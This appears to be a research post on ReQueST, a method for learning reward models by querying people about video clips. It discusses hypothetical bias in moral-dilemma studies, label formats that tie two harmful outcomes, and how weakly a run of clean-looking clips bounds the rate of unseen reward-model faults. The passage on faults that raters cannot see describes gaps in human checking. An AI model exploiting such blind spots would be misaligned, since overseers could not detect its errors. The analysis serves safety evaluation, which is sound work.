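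The money experiment is weaker evidence against ReQueST than its large numbers make it seem. Its participants kept the money because they stood to gain from it, whereas a person judging a simulated robot gains nothing when the robot takes money and lets someone get hurt. The hypothetical answer may also be the better one to train on, since most people would want a robot to follow the principle they endorse, even if they abandon it themselves for £12.

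The mouse experiment is harder to dismiss because participants had nothing to gain from either choice, but it isn't clear what the difference between 34% and 16% reflects. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that it need not involve a change in moral reasoning. It may be what they call a response bias, where real conditions make people more willing to act.

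In the standard model of such a bias, each person has some inclination to press the button and presses it if that inclination exceeds a threshold. If the inclinations follow a bell curve, lowering the threshold by about 0.58 standard deviations would raise the share who press from 66% to 84%. The hypothetical answers could then still rank situations correctly by how strongly they call for action, and the error would be in the threshold. A reward model trained on those answers would learn the right order but might make the agent too slow to intervene.

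Evidence on how people judge others' actions is more directly relevant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets accept other critics' point that hypothetical dilemmas help to explain how people judge others, even if they don't predict what people would do themselves. These judgements depend on context too. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) found that people judged the same choice differently depending on the role of the person making it, and that the difference reversed when the dilemma moved from a trolley to a more familiar setting. People may therefore hold a robot to a different standard from a human driver, and that standard may change with the setting shown in the clip.

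Video may reduce the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave participants increasing amounts of information about the imagined situation, and with each increase the answers moved closer to what people had really done. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* found that people took dilemmas based on historic events more seriously than trolley problems and spent longer on them. A clip of a car approaching a pedestrian gives far more context than a sentence describing it, but viewers still know that the event didn't happen.

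Hypothetical bias probably matters little for most of the labels in ReQueST, because a person who says that a car is on the grass is reporting what the picture shows. The problem arises when every option is bad, as when a car must hit either a pothole or another vehicle. Such cases may be a small share of the clips, but a search for informative questions is meant to find them.

The answer format can matter more than the bias. If the user can only call a transition good, unsafe or neutral, they may call both trolley outcomes unsafe. Both then get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about whether to divert the train. The safety labels that Kazantzidis and colleagues use have the same problem, since two unsafe clips count as a tie. An ordinary comparison would record which outcome the user prefers, so a question about two harmful outcomes needs one even if the rest of the training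 uses labels.

### What the queries reveal before deployment

Reddy and colleagues consider the queries a safer way to find the reward model's mistakes than deploying an agent, because the user can inspect the model before any agent acts on it. The queries can also bring up situations that the user had not thought about. For example, a query about whether to divert a train towards someone can show the user that the reward model is uncertain about the answer, and the user may be uncertain too.

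This is a real advantage, but a set of clips that all look fine is limited evidence of safety. Suppose people watch 100 clips that the search has optimised for high predicted reward, as many as Rahtz and colleagues used, and notice nothing wrong. If 3% of the clips the search produces were faulty and people always noticed, the chance of 100 good clips would be about 5%. So the test can rule out only fault rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. If people notice just half of the faults, that limit rises to about 6%. For a fault that nobody can see, the test sets no limit at all.

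A team could estimate how many faults raters miss by adding clips with known outcomes to the ones people rate. Some would come from recordings in which something went wrong a few seconds after the clip ends, and others from similar recordings in which nothing went wrong. If people rate the two groups alike, the clips are too short or the danger is not visible in them, and more labels of the same kind would not help.
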